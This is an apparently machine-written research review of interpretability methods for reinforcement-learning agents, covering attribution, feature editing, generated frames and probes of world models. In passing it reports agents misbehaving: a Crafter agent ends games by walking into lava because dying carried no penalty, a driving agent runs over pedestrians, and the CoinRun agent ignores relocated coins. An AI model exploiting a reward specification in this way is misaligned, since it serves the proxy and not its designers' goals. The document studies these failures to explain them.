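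### From hidden units to coloured objects

The team divided the value estimate among the activations of this layer with a method called integrated gradients. If $a$ is the list of activations and $F$ is the rest of the network, so that $V(o_t) = F(a)$, the attribution is

$$a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha$$

A simpler method would multiply each activation by its gradient, but this fails when a unit's effect levels off. Suppose a coin-detecting unit adds 0.05 to the value for each unit of activation up to 2, and nothing beyond that. At an activation of 4 the gradient is zero, so the simpler method attributes nothing to the coin. Averaging the gradient from 0 to 4 gives 0.025, and multiplying by 4 gives the correct contribution of 0.10. The attributions add up to $V(o_t) - F(0)$, the difference between the value estimate and what the network would output if every activation in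 the layer were zero. The team called positive attributions "good news" and negative ones "bad news".

A display of 32 channels would be hard to follow, so the team reduced them with non-negative matrix factorisation. They computed the attributions for a few thousand frames and put them in a large table $X$, with a row for each position in each frame and a column for each channel. The method then finds two smaller tables with no negative entries whose product is close to the original:

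$$X \approx WH$$

Each row of $H$ is a feature, a weighted mix of channels, and $W$ gives the strength of each feature at each position. Attributions can be negative, so the team first separated the positive and negative parts and stacked them as extra rows. Most of the features consisted almost entirely of one channel. The team also tried factorising the activations, but factorising attributions gave more relevant features, because a channel can respond strongly to something that has no effect on the value.

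The team labelled each feature by hand after looking at the patches of real frames that produced its strongest responses. The labels included "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle" and "enemy moving left", and some covered more than one object, such as "agent or enemy moving right". The coin feature also responded to the small square in the top left corner that encodes horizontal speed, when the square was white. A label may therefore describe what a feature detects in only one part of the screen.

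The interface plays a recording of the game with coloured circles over the objects. Good news and bad news appear in separate panels, and a larger circle means a stronger attribution. The interface also shows the value estimate and action probabilities at every step.

The sign of an attribution is less reliable than its size. Saws sometimes received positive attribution despite being hazards, and the team's best guess was that this happened because some objects tend to appear together. For example, suppose the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of a level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the long wall beside it, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. As long as every level ends with both, the two arrangements give the same total, so training doesn't favour either.

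### Failed levels and false detections

The agent failed about 1 level in 200. The team went through a few failures step by step and could usually explain them. In one, an enemy passed in front of a saw while the agent was in the air, and the saw reappeared too late for the agent to avoid it. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump, which made it step off a box and onto an enemy. In a third, the platform where it was about to land moved below the edge of the screen, and the agent fell short. Many failures also involved an unlucky draw from the policy's probabilities.

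To find errors in the value function, the team searched for steps where the outcome differed sharply from the estimate. They used a standard score called the generalised advantage estimate:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k \left[ r_{t+k} + \gamma V(o_{t+k+1}) - V(o_{t+k}) \right]$$

The bracket is how much better or worse each step turned out than the value function estimated. With $\gamma = 0.999$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the score adds up these amounts over roughly the next 20 steps. An extreme score means that something unexpected happened or the estimate was wrong.

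The search found two false detections. In one frame, the value jumped from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin feature. In the other, it fell from 94% to 85% when the agent's grey-blue character, crouching against a mottled background, activated the saw feature. The explanation for the coin is more convincing, because the frame with the false saw also contained a real one. Most of the features in that frame also had both large positive and large negative attributions, which the team couldn't explain. Each error lasted one step and did not affect the agent's behaviour.

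A false detection can do more damage when it persists. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) studied VPT, an agent that learned to play Minecraft from 70,000 hours of video and then from reward. VPT normally starts a game by chopping down the nearest tree. The researchers placed a villager in brown clothes under some leaves and fenced it in with invisible blocks. In roughly 30% of episodes, the agent punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches. Villagers who were free to move usually ran off, and the agent did not keep attacking them. The researchers designed the scene because they suspected that vision networks in general rely on superficial features, so visualising the network's internals contributed little to the discovery. The behaviour is good evidence that the agent treats the villager as a tree, but, as with the diver in Seaquest, it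 doesn't show whether the network has a category for trees.

### Editing the network to hide an object

If the saw feature really is how the CoinRun agent detects saws, removing it should make the agent run into them and leave the rest of its play intact. The team tested this by changing the weights of the next layer. If $v$ is the mix of channels that makes up the feature, the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{\top}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

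deletes the part of any activation that lies along $v$ and keeps everything else. Multiplying the next layer's weights by $P$ prevents that layer from receiving the feature. Because most features were nearly single channels, the edit amounts to disconnecting one channel.

The table shows how often each agent failed over 10,000 levels, sorted by what it hit.

| Agent | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
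|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Saw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible saws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the saw feature made collisions with saws about 34 times as common and had no measurable effect on other failures. This is strong evidence that the label is correct, because the team used the interface to predict a specific failure and then produced it. The other edit was slightly less precise, as it also increased collisions with enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can turn round.

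The last row gives the failure rate of an agent that cannot see saws at all. The edited agent's failure rate rose only about 39% as much, so it was still avoiding many saws. Repeating the edit raised this to around 50%, and the team could not go further without harming the agent's other abilities. They concluded that the network has other ways of detecting saws, which the interface did not identify. An object that seems to have one feature in the interface may therefore have several in the network, in which case removing the one shown would not remove the agent's ability to detect the object.

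### The number of training levels

The team found interpretable features mainly in the third layer. Earlier layers seemed to contain memorised colour patterns, and later ones contained mixtures of objects that were hard to decipher. The game's level generator varies the arrangement of objects but uses only a handful of drawings and a few simple rules. The team therefore proposed the "diversity hypothesis" that interpretable features arise at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data vary enough at that level. An agent trained on a few layouts can memorise them, so it has little need for a general saw detector. The team expected enough variety to produce such features often but not always, because a feature must also be useful for the task.

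To test the hypothesis, they trained agents on different numbers of levels, two agents for each number. Two researchers then rated eight features per agent without being told how many levels the agent had trained on. The raters judged whether each feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the value made sense. The table gives averages over both agents and, for the feature ratings, over both raters.

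| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on, so their training scores did not reveal the difference. In one agent trained on 100 levels, the estimated value rose smoothly through each level and the features mostly detected irrelevant background objects. The network had apparently memorised how many steps remained.

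The ratings are noisy. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters could sometimes guess the number of levels from the smoothness of the value curve, and they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. The team therefore called the results "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis "highly unproven". The criteria are also partly circular, because the raters marked a feature down if background objects affected the value, and relying on the background is one way an agent memorises levels. The data do support the warning that an interface like this one may reveal little about an agent trained on only a few hundred levels.

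### The coin in the agent that ignores coins

In the team's interface, coins usually raised the agent's predicted reward, but this may not mean that the agent is trying to reach them. The moved-coin researchers tested the same published agent, and it ran past the coin just as their own agents had.

The two findings are compatible. In training, the coin and the end wall always appeared together, so the value function's estimate can depend heavily on the coin even if the policy's behaviour doesn't. The attribution describes how the network computes its estimate for a familiar frame, and may not hold for the policy or for frames with the coin in an unfamiliar place.

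Langosco and colleagues drew attribution maps for their own agent from the gradient of its value estimate with respect to the pixels. They ignored the gradient's signs, which were as hard to interpret as in the earlier study. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, and sometimes enemies and saws as well. This suggested that the wall mattered more than the coin, but the researchers couldn't rule out that the coin mattered somewhat. Comparing the agent's value estimates for frames with and without a coin showed much more directly whether the coin mattered.

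An early analysis by the same group had gone further. They used the interpretability team's tools on levels with moved coins and found that the coin generally no longer had a positive attribution. Coins also turned up in several features, mixed with saws or coloured ground, where previously there had been one clear coin feature. A commenter in an online discussion raised several problems with this analysis:

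- The agent had trained on the original CoinRun, but the test levels came from a later version without the speed squares in the corner. The observations were therefore unfamiliar in more ways than the position of the coin.
- The researchers had used the moved-coin levels both to choose the features and to calculate the attributions. The old coin feature might still have affected the value, but too weakly for the factorisation to select it. They could have checked by choosing the features on ordinary levels and keeping them fixed.
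- A weaker attribution could mean that the coin feature responded less to a moved coin, or that it responded as before and the later layers made less use of it. The analysis didn't separate these.
- The example patches show only a feature's strongest responses. A feature that gives coins a small weight may still have coins in most of its examples.

These objections concern the explanation of the agent's behaviour, not the behaviour itself, which is visible in recordings. It remains unclear whether the agent fails to detect a moved coin or detects it but does not use it.

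Every training level had its coin at the end, so training on more such levels would not have solved the problem by itself. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. Langosco and colleagues also built a maze to separate an object's colour from its shape. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding cases where the red line was in the way, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time. If a researcher had labelled one of this agent's features "line detector", the label would have fitted every training frame but missed colour, the property that mattered most to the agent's behaviour.

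### Images optimised from noise

A researcher can generate an image that excites a unit instead of searching recordings for one. The usual method starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts every pixel in the direction that increases the unit's activation. In networks that classify photographs, this often produces recognisable textures and parts of objects. For the CoinRun agent, it produced only featureless clouds of colour in every layer after the first. The interpretability team tried shifting the image slightly between steps, penalising extreme colours and retraining the agent with randomly generated drawings of the objects, but none of these changes noticeably helped.

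They attribute this to how little vision CoinRun requires. The game uses only a few drawings, so a network can recognise a coin from a small group of pixels. That shortcut works on real frames, but a noise image can contain many other patterns that trigger it. An optimiser that can change every pixel finds these patterns long before it finds anything like a coin.

The method has occasionally worked better on Atari games. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) compared agents from seven learning algorithms. In Seaquest, an image optimised for one output of a Rainbow agent seemed to show the submarine's position and the seabed, but images for a DQN agent showed nothing readable. Real frames were more useful. In a video of another agent's activations, the researchers spotted a unit that seemed to detect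 submarines, and the image patches that activated it most did contain submarines. They suggested restricting the optimiser to images from a generative model, a network trained to produce game frames.

### Frames drawn to order

Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built such a system. They recorded 10,000 frames of an agent playing and trained an encoder to compress each frame into a code of 100 numbers. A decoder learned to draw the frame again from the code. The two networks belong to the researchers' tool, and the agent itself stays fixed throughout. Their training minimises

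$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_p w_p\,(\hat{o}_p - o_p)^2 + \eta\,\lVert y(o) - y(\hat{o}) \rVert^2 + \lambda\, D_{KL}$$

The first term compares the drawn frame $\hat o$ with the original $o$, pixel by pixel. The weight $w_p$ is the pixel's share of the agent's saliency, so a tiny ball in Pong counts for more than a large empty background. The second term compares the agent's outputs $y$ for the two frames. The third keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve, so a random code should also produce a plausible frame.

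Rupprecht and colleagues checked the drawings by letting agents play while seeing only reconstructed frames. In Pong, the agent's average score was 14 with real frames, −8 with frames from a standard model of this type, and 14 with the full method. But in Q\*bert, the score fell from 64 to 31. The drawings for that game evidently lack something the agent needs, so conclusions based on them deserve less trust.

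The user then chooses a target, such as a frame in which every action has a low Q-value. A search adjusts the code, draws the frame, passes it to the agent and follows the gradient towards the target. Only the code can change, so the search should stay among images that look like the game. The targets use a smooth version of the maximum, which has a useful gradient for every action:

$$M(q) = \frac{\sum_i q_i e^{\beta q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta q_k}}, \qquad m(q) = -M(-q)$$

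Here $q$ is the list of Q-values, and $m$ is the corresponding smooth minimum. With $\beta = 2$ and Q-values of 2, 1 and −3, $M$ is 1.88 and $m$ is −3.00.

| Aim of the search | Kind of frame it should produce |
|---|---|
| Lower $M(q)$ | Even the best action has a low value |
| Raise $m(q)$ | Even the worst action has a high value |
| Raise $M(q) - m(q)$ | The choice of action matters a great deal |
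| Raise one action's Q-value | The agent rates this action highly |

In Seaquest, the submarine has to surface before it runs out of oxygen. Rupprecht and colleagues generated frames in which the agent assigned a high value to "up", and many showed a nearly empty oxygen meter, as expected. But so did the frames for every other action, so the researchers suspected that the agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen was low. They watched it play several games and found that it mostly died of suffocation. The recordings contained the same information, but a handful of generated frames were much quicker to review than 10,000 real ones.

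Rupprecht and colleagues also trained agents in a driving simulator. Frames generated for the braking action mostly showed cars and people ahead, but some showed an empty road, which revealed that the agent braked unnecessarily. Another agent trained in a town where pedestrians crossed only when it was safe. The frames with the lowest values contained red lights, other cars and junctions, but none showed the car about to hit a person. They inferred that the agent had not learned that pedestrians matter. When they moved it to a town where people looked at their phones while crossing, it ran them over.

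The drive through the second town established the flaw. The absence of pedestrians from the generated scenes was weaker evidence than it may seem. The generative model had learned from the agent's own training environment, where people hardly ever stepped in front of the car, so it may have been unable to draw such a scene even if the agent would have given it a very low value. The saliency weights also let the model draw objects inaccurately if the agent ignores them.

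The frames are also not simply copies of the recordings. In 73% of the generated samples, more than a fifth of the pixels differed clearly from those in the closest training frame. This comparison does not show whether the situations in the frames could occur.

### The smallest change that would alter the action

Generated frames can also help explain a particular decision. A counterfactual frame is the current frame changed as little as possible so that the agent would choose a different action. According to *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) developed the first method for creating such frames for reinforcement-learning agents, in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*.

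The method needs a network that can redraw a scene to suit a different action. An encoder turns the frame into a code $E(o)$, and a generator draws a frame from that code and a list of action probabilities. Without further constraints, the generator would ignore the probabilities, since the code already contains everything needed to copy the frame. Olson and colleagues therefore train another network to predict the action probabilities from the code, and train the encoder to make those predictions inaccurate. This removes information about the action from the code, so the generator has to get it from the probabilities.

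The search for a small change takes place in a compressed version of the agent's latent state. If $z$ is the latent state, $E_w$ compresses it and $D_w$ restores it, the method looks for

$$z_w^* = \arg\min_{z_w} \left\{ \lVert z_w - E_w(z) \rVert^2 + \log\left(1 - \pi(a' \mid D_w(z_w))\right) \right\}$$

The first term keeps the new state close to the old one, and the second favours states in which the desired action $a'$ is likely. The generator then produces a frame from the original code and the new action probabilities.

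In one Space Invaders example, the agent moves left and shoots, and the counterfactual frame shows that it would move right if a particular alien were absent. In Seaquest, an enemy has to appear on the left before the submarine turns round and fires. In another Seaquest frame, the generator drew the player's submarine in both its old and new positions, although the game never contains two submarines. Small objects such as bullets sometimes disappeared. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows a Ms. Pac-Man frame from this method in which Ms. Pac-Man is missing, and contrasts it with one from a later method that keeps her partly visible. When 30 people rated Space Invaders frames from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real), real frames averaged 4.97 and counterfactual ones 4.00.

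A realistic frame can still be a wrong explanation. The search checks that the altered latent state would produce the new action, but it doesn't show the finished frame to the agent. The generator has learned which scenes tend to accompany which action probabilities, so an object it adds may be correlated with the action without causing it. The agent also receives four frames at a time, while the generator draws only one. Passing the altered frame to the agent, together with suitable earlier frames, would test whether the agent actually chooses the new action.

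Counterfactual frames exposed one flaw that Olson and colleagues had deliberately given an agent. They trained the agent without letting it see its own ship, and the ship stayed in the same place in all of its counterfactual frames. After seeing such frames, 27 of 30 people could tell which of two agents was faulty, compared with 17 who could tell from videos alone.

### Scenes edited in the simulator

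These doubts about drawn frames don't arise if the researcher can change the game itself. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) does this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The agent receives a list of symbols for the things around it and in its inventory, so the researcher can add a diamond by changing one symbol. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and it needs an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond.

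If the value function merely associated diamonds with reward, adding one should always raise the estimate. If it reflects the rule, the estimate should be highest when the agent has both a diamond in view and an iron pickaxe:

$$V(\text{diamond, pickaxe}) > \max\{V(\text{diamond only}),\ V(\text{pickaxe only}),\ V(\text{neither})\}$$

Naderi and colleagues excluded scenes in which the agent already had the materials to make the pickaxe. The inequality held in 95.61% of the remaining scenes, compared with 25% expected from a random ordering. For iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, the same inequality held in 87.67% of scenes. A ripe plant, which the agent can eat for a reward, had a higher value than an unripe one in 99.31% of scenes.

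These results show that the value estimate depends on the combination of object and tool. Naderi and colleagues also say that the value function contains a world model. That doesn't follow from these tests, because a network could learn that the combination is valuable without predicting what happens when the agent starts to dig.

The edits also explained why the value estimate fell towards zero as each game went on, although the agent has no memory of what it has already achieved. Swapping inventories between early and late scenes showed that a late-game inventory lowered the estimate in both kinds of scene in 89.1% of pairs. The network was using the inventory to estimate how much reward was left. With little left to gain and small penalties for losing health, the agent ended 69.0% of its games by walking into lava, which carried no penalty. Adding a penalty of 2 for dying stopped this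 and improved the agent's performance on the hardest tasks.

Few environments are this easy to edit. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have so far applied counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning only in simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

Most of these scenes are also single moments, while many mistakes develop over several steps. *Saliency as causality*, an undated and unfinished draft, proposes a way to study sequences. It describes a recurrent network trained to imitate CoinRun and connected to a frozen agent. Gradients can flow backwards through both, so a researcher can trace a jump to something that happened many steps earlier, or search for a sequence in which the agent's value estimate suddenly drops. The imitation had plain black backgrounds and sometimes carried on after the agent reached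 the coin. In one test, the agent's internal direction for "saw" was replaced with its direction for "box", which is safe to land on. The draft reports that the agent then jumped onto saws much more often, but it has only a "TODO" in place of the statistics.

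## Maps and game states read out of an agent's memory

A heat map covers only the current observation, so it can't show what an agent has stored about a place it has left. To show that, researchers train a decoder to draw a map of the surroundings from the agent's latent state, or a probe to estimate a quantity such as the position of a ball. The simulator supplies the correct answers for this training, but the agent never receives them.

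### Training a decoder without changing the agent

The researchers run the agent and record its latent state $z_t$ at each step, together with the true map $m_t$. They then adjust the decoder's weights $\psi$ until its drawings match the true maps as closely as possible:

$$\min_\psi \sum_t \ell\left(D_\psi(\operatorname{sg}(z_t)),\ m_t\right)$$

The error $\ell$ is usually the squared difference for an image, or a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability for a choice between "wall" and "no wall". The operator sg, for "stop gradient", passes the latent state on unchanged but blocks the training signal from reaching the agent. If the agent has finished training, freezing its weights has the same effect.

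A decoder of this kind can draw things that are off screen because the latent state depends on the whole history of observations. Suppose an agent walks past a red tower and turns away. If the decoder then draws the tower in the right place, in a city it has never trained on, the tower's colour and position must have come from the latent state, since the current image doesn't contain them. This doesn't apply to features that all the cities share, because the decoder can learn those during its training and will draw them regardless of what the agent has stored.

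### A map drawn from first-person views

Gregor and colleagues wanted a latent state good enough to predict future observations, and they used map decoding to find out what it contained. In their design, one recurrent network updates the latent state with each new image and action. A second one, called SimCore, starts from that latent state and runs forward on actions alone:

$$s^0 = z_t, \qquad s^{k+1} = g(s^k, a_{t+k}), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\sum_k \log p(o_{t+k} \mid s^k)$$

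The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the network assigns a high probability to the frame that appeared $k$ steps later. SimCore receives no images, so its run is an open-loop rollout, and anything specific it predicts about the scenery has to come from $z_t$. The gradient flows back through the rollout and trains the first network to keep the information needed for these predictions.

A network trained to predict only the next frame gains almost nothing by storing a red tower behind the agent, because that frame looks almost the same as the last few, shifted slightly, and the network can predict it well from them alone. Twelve steps later the agent may have turned round, and the network can't predict the tower unless it has stored it. One-step prediction would be enough if it were perfect, since the probability of a whole sequence of future frames is a product of one-step probabilities. When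 Gregor and colleagues varied the prediction length from 1 to 12 steps, longer predictions made both the map and the agent's position easier to decode, up to a point.

They also compared training objectives. The generative objective above requires a probability distribution over images, and another version predicts a single image. A third, the contrastive objective, produces no image and only requires the network to distinguish the correct match for a given moment from alternatives taken from the same walk and other walks.

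The contrastive objective gave the most accurate position at every prediction length but poor maps. Gregor and colleagues suggest that a precise location is very useful for telling one moment of a walk from another. Telling two cities apart is easy when their buildings vary so much, so storing a layout helps little. The generative objective gave the best maps and gained the most from longer predictions. The researchers had expected this because several different frames are possible many steps ahead, and a single predicted image can't represent them all.

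The best maps came from combining the generative objective with a memory that merges new information into what it already holds. With 12-step predictions, these maps had a squared error of about 117, compared with about 160 for the contrastive objective with one-step predictions. The two setups differ in objective, prediction length and type of memory, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these.

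### The Random City figure

These maps show Random City, a flat plain with coloured boxes for buildings. The simulator rearranges the boxes for each episode. The main figure has five rows of pictures, and most later displays of an agent's memory include some of the same parts.

| Row | Pictures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First-person frames from the start of an episode | The environment, as input to the network |
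| 2 | The true map from above | The environment, hidden from the network |
| 3 | A map from above, decoded from the latent state | The separate decoder |
| 4 | First-person frames after 170 steps | The environment |
| 5 | Predicted first-person frames for the same stretch | SimCore's rollout from the latent state and the actions |

Comparing rows 1, 2 and 3 tests the agent's memory. Each building appears on the decoded map when it comes into view and stays there, in about the right place, after it leaves the view. A viewer needs row 1 to tell whether a building on the map is remembered or currently in view, and row 2 to tell whether it is real.

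In the predicted rollout in rows 4 and 5, the correct buildings come into view as the camera rotates. In one respect this is better evidence than the map, because the network's own predictions depend on the stored layout, whereas the map shows only that a separate decoder can extract it.

In this experiment, a hand-written program walked between random places and the network learned to predict what the program would see, without any reinforcement learning. The figure therefore shows what a network can learn to store through prediction, which may differ from what an agent trained on reward stores.

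The maps became less reliable when Gregor and colleagues trained the network and a policy together. In DeepMind Lab, a collection of 3D games, the decoder's error varied widely during training. The researchers thought that learning from reward might be disturbing the latent state, or that the network might be changing how it stored the map too quickly for the decoder to adapt. Adding SimCore helped the agents learn faster. Longer predictions improved the maps but did not increase reward further, perhaps because the agent could navigate by landmarks on the horizon without a map.

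Another agent collected yellow blocks in a large, natural-looking terrain. Places on its decoded map faded the longer they stayed out of view. In this environment, the researchers also trained a decoder that generates many possible maps from one latent state. These maps should agree about places the agent has stored and differ elsewhere, a distinction that a single blurred map shows poorly.

In *World Discovery Models*, Azar, Piot and colleagues (2019) used a decoder that outputs a probability for each possible position of an object. Their agent explored five rooms but observed only the 5 by 5 cells around it. Their display shows the true and predicted views from above side by side. In one run, the agent left a room where a green object was bouncing between the walls, and the decoder kept tracking the object with a small error while the agent was elsewhere.

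In another run, the decoder's uncertainty about a stationary object vanished as soon as the agent found it. Azar and colleagues think this happened because the agent had learned that there is only one such object. But the decoder was trained on the true positions, so it could equally have learned that rule itself.

### The decoder's share of the work

In *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes*, Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner (2022) provide a way to estimate how much of a map comes from memory. Their benchmark, Memory Maze, generates a new maze with coloured objects for each episode and gives the agent only a first-person view. They trained world models on recorded walks, then trained probes to draw the floor plan and locate the objects. They scored only the second half of each 1,000-step walk, using the first half as time to explore.

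| Source of the prediction | Walls correct, 9×9 maze | Walls correct, 15×15 maze | Object error, 9×9 | Object error, 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same average answer every time | 80.8% | 78.3% | 23.9 | 64.8 |
| Current frame only | 84.1% | 78.7% | 17.2 | 56.2 |
| Best world model's latent state | 94.0% | 80.5% | 6.2 | 33.8 |
| Network trained directly on the true answers | 99.7% | 88.5% | 0.3 | 9.2 |

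Giving the same average floor plan for every maze already gets 80.8% of squares right, because most squares don't change from maze to maze, so a score of 94% is less impressive than it looks. In the large maze, the latent state improves accuracy by less than two percentage points over the current frame alone. The latent state does much better on the objects, with roughly half the error of giving the same average answer every time.

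Pasukonis and colleagues used a probe with four hidden layers and gave it the agent's true position and heading. A linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum of the latent state's numbers, performed poorly, while using more than four hidden layers barely helped. When the four-layer probe read an untrained network, it did only slightly better than the constant answer. The map therefore depends on what the world model learned, though the probe may still do a good deal of computation to draw it.

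In *Grid or Nodes?*, McMillen and Yilmaz (2026) studied FloWM, a world model that stores a room full of sliding blocks in a grid, with one set of features for each cell of the floor. FloWM received 70 frames and then had to keep track of the blocks for 70 more steps from the agent's actions alone. The researchers read the same frozen memory with two probes. A linear probe applied to one cell at a time found 66% of the blocks that were out of view, and a large network applied to the whole grid found 89%. For blocks in view, the two probes scored 96% and 97%.

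The larger probe needed neighbouring cells, or a complicated combination of features, to locate about a quarter of the hidden blocks it found. It had 7 million weights for each colour of block, more than half as many as FloWM has. A display based on this probe would show a third more hidden blocks than one based on the simpler probe, although both would use the same memory.

Blocks also became easier to read from the memory when they came back into view, even though the model received no new images. McMillen and Yilmaz attribute this to FloWM drawing its predicted frame and writing it back into the memory. This step adds no information about the blocks, but it seems to make the existing information more accessible.

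### Probes of two Atari world models

A probe can also recover a few numbers that define the state of a game. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, did this for two world models of Breakout and Pong: IRIS, which predicts each frame as a sequence of codes, and DIAMOND, which draws frames by removing noise. Zhang recorded 10,000 frames per game and took the true positions and scores from the console's memory. For every layer, Zhang trained a linear probe and a small neural network, and tested them on frames they had not trained on. The measure of success is

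$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the true value, $\hat{y}_i$ the probe's estimate and $\bar{y}$ the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always gives the average scores 0. A negative score is worse than that. The table shows the results for Breakout, using the best layer of each world model.

| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
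|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly initialised model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, small network | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, small network | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

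We learn little about the world models from the near-perfect results for the paddle and score, because a linear probe recovers both equally well from the raw pixels. The results for the ball are more informative, but the comparison with raw pixels may overstate how well the models did. A 64-by-64-pixel colour image contains 12,288 numbers, and each probe trained on only 8,000 frames. The pixel probe's strongly negative scores suggest that it fitted chance patterns in those frames.

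The probe is least accurate on the ball's vertical position, where an $R^2$ of 0.58 means the typical error is still about 65% of what one would get by always guessing the average height. A marker drawn on the screen at the probe's estimate would be in roughly the right column but often at the wrong height. Small networks did little better than linear probes, so the problem is probably not that the position is encoded in a mildly non-linear way. In Pong, both models scored at least 0.95 for the ball's position. Zhang suggests that Pong is easier because it has no bricks and fewer objects, but this doesn't explain why height is so much harder to recover than horizontal position within Breakout.

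The ball is normally visible on the screen, so these probes don't test memory in the way the maps do. The part of IRIS that compresses single images already gave 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the layers that predict the future raised this only to 0.85. Zhang notes that probes of single frames may miss what those later layers contribute.

### Shifting the latent state along a probe's direction

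Zhang also tested whether IRIS uses the information that the probes found. A linear probe's estimate rises fastest along one direction in the latent state, $\hat w$. Zhang moved the state along this direction by various amounts, $h' = h + \alpha \hat w$, and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the model's next prediction changed. Larger shifts produced larger changes, with a correlation of 0.97 for the paddle and for each coordinate of the ball. Zhang concludes that these results confirm "functional use".

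That conclusion needs a comparison with random directions, and Zhang reports none. For a small shift along any direction $u$, the divergence is approximately

$$D_{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2\, u^\top F u$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the prediction is to each direction. The divergence therefore grows with the square of the shift along every direction that affects the prediction at all, including most random ones. If the shifts are evenly spaced, the correlation between $|\alpha|$ and $\alpha^2$ is itself about 0.97. Zhang's figure is what one would expect from almost any direction.

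The sizes of the changes are more informative than the correlations. At the largest shift Zhang quotes, the paddle direction changed the prediction about 16 times as much as the ball directions did (0.033 against 0.002). IRIS is therefore more sensitive to some directions than to others, but the ball directions could still have no more effect than a random one. The divergence also doesn't show what changed in the predicted frame. A more convincing test would shift the state until the probe's estimate of the ball's position moved ten pixels to the right, then check that the ball in the predicted frame moved the same distance and the paddle stayed still.

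In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested a world model of two colliding discs by editing its 192-number latent state once to change one disc's velocity. They let the model continue for 12 steps without further input and compared its predictions with the simulator's output after the same change. The edit used only four directions, which they had derived from examples of changed velocities. Two of three newly trained models met all the requirements, and the third met some. Random edits of equal size failed in all three.

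Liu and Chen's next experiment would have been misleading without controls. When they tried to edit a disc's position, the predictions met the basic accuracy threshold in all three models, but they also met it after a random edit and after no edit at all. Liu and Chen therefore counted the position edits as a failure. Their set-up was easier than Zhang's because the model received numerical positions and velocities instead of images and had trained on examples of edited trajectories.

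Research on the board game Othello provides more specific evidence. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses a network that learned to predict moves. A probe could reconstruct the board from the network's activations, and editing those activations shifted the predicted moves towards ones that would be legal on the edited board. A random disturbance could easily change the predictions, but would be very unlikely to make them follow the rules for a particular different position.

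### Unused information and failed probes

Information can be easy to decode from a model and still be of little use for choosing actions. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of a world model on a task in which an agent pushes a block to a target. A planner chose the actions whose predicted outcome was closest to the goal, measured by the distance between latent states. Probes for the task's state and actions gave almost the same results for all four versions, with $R^2$ differing by at most 0.03, but the success rate ranged from 49% to 93%. In the more successful versions, distance between latent states corresponded more closely to real progress, a correspondence the probes didn't measure.

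In Memory Maze, storing objects' positions more accurately improved an agent's behaviour. Pasukonis and colleagues let the object probe's training signal flow back into the world model of an agent called Dreamer, so that the model learned to store these positions. In the 11×11 maze, the average number of targets the agent reached rose from 31.4 to 44.5, about the same as a human player. Because this agent had access to the true positions during training, its map is not evidence of what an agent learns unaided. *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models* (2024) later reported an unaided agent that beat the human score in mazes up to 13×13.

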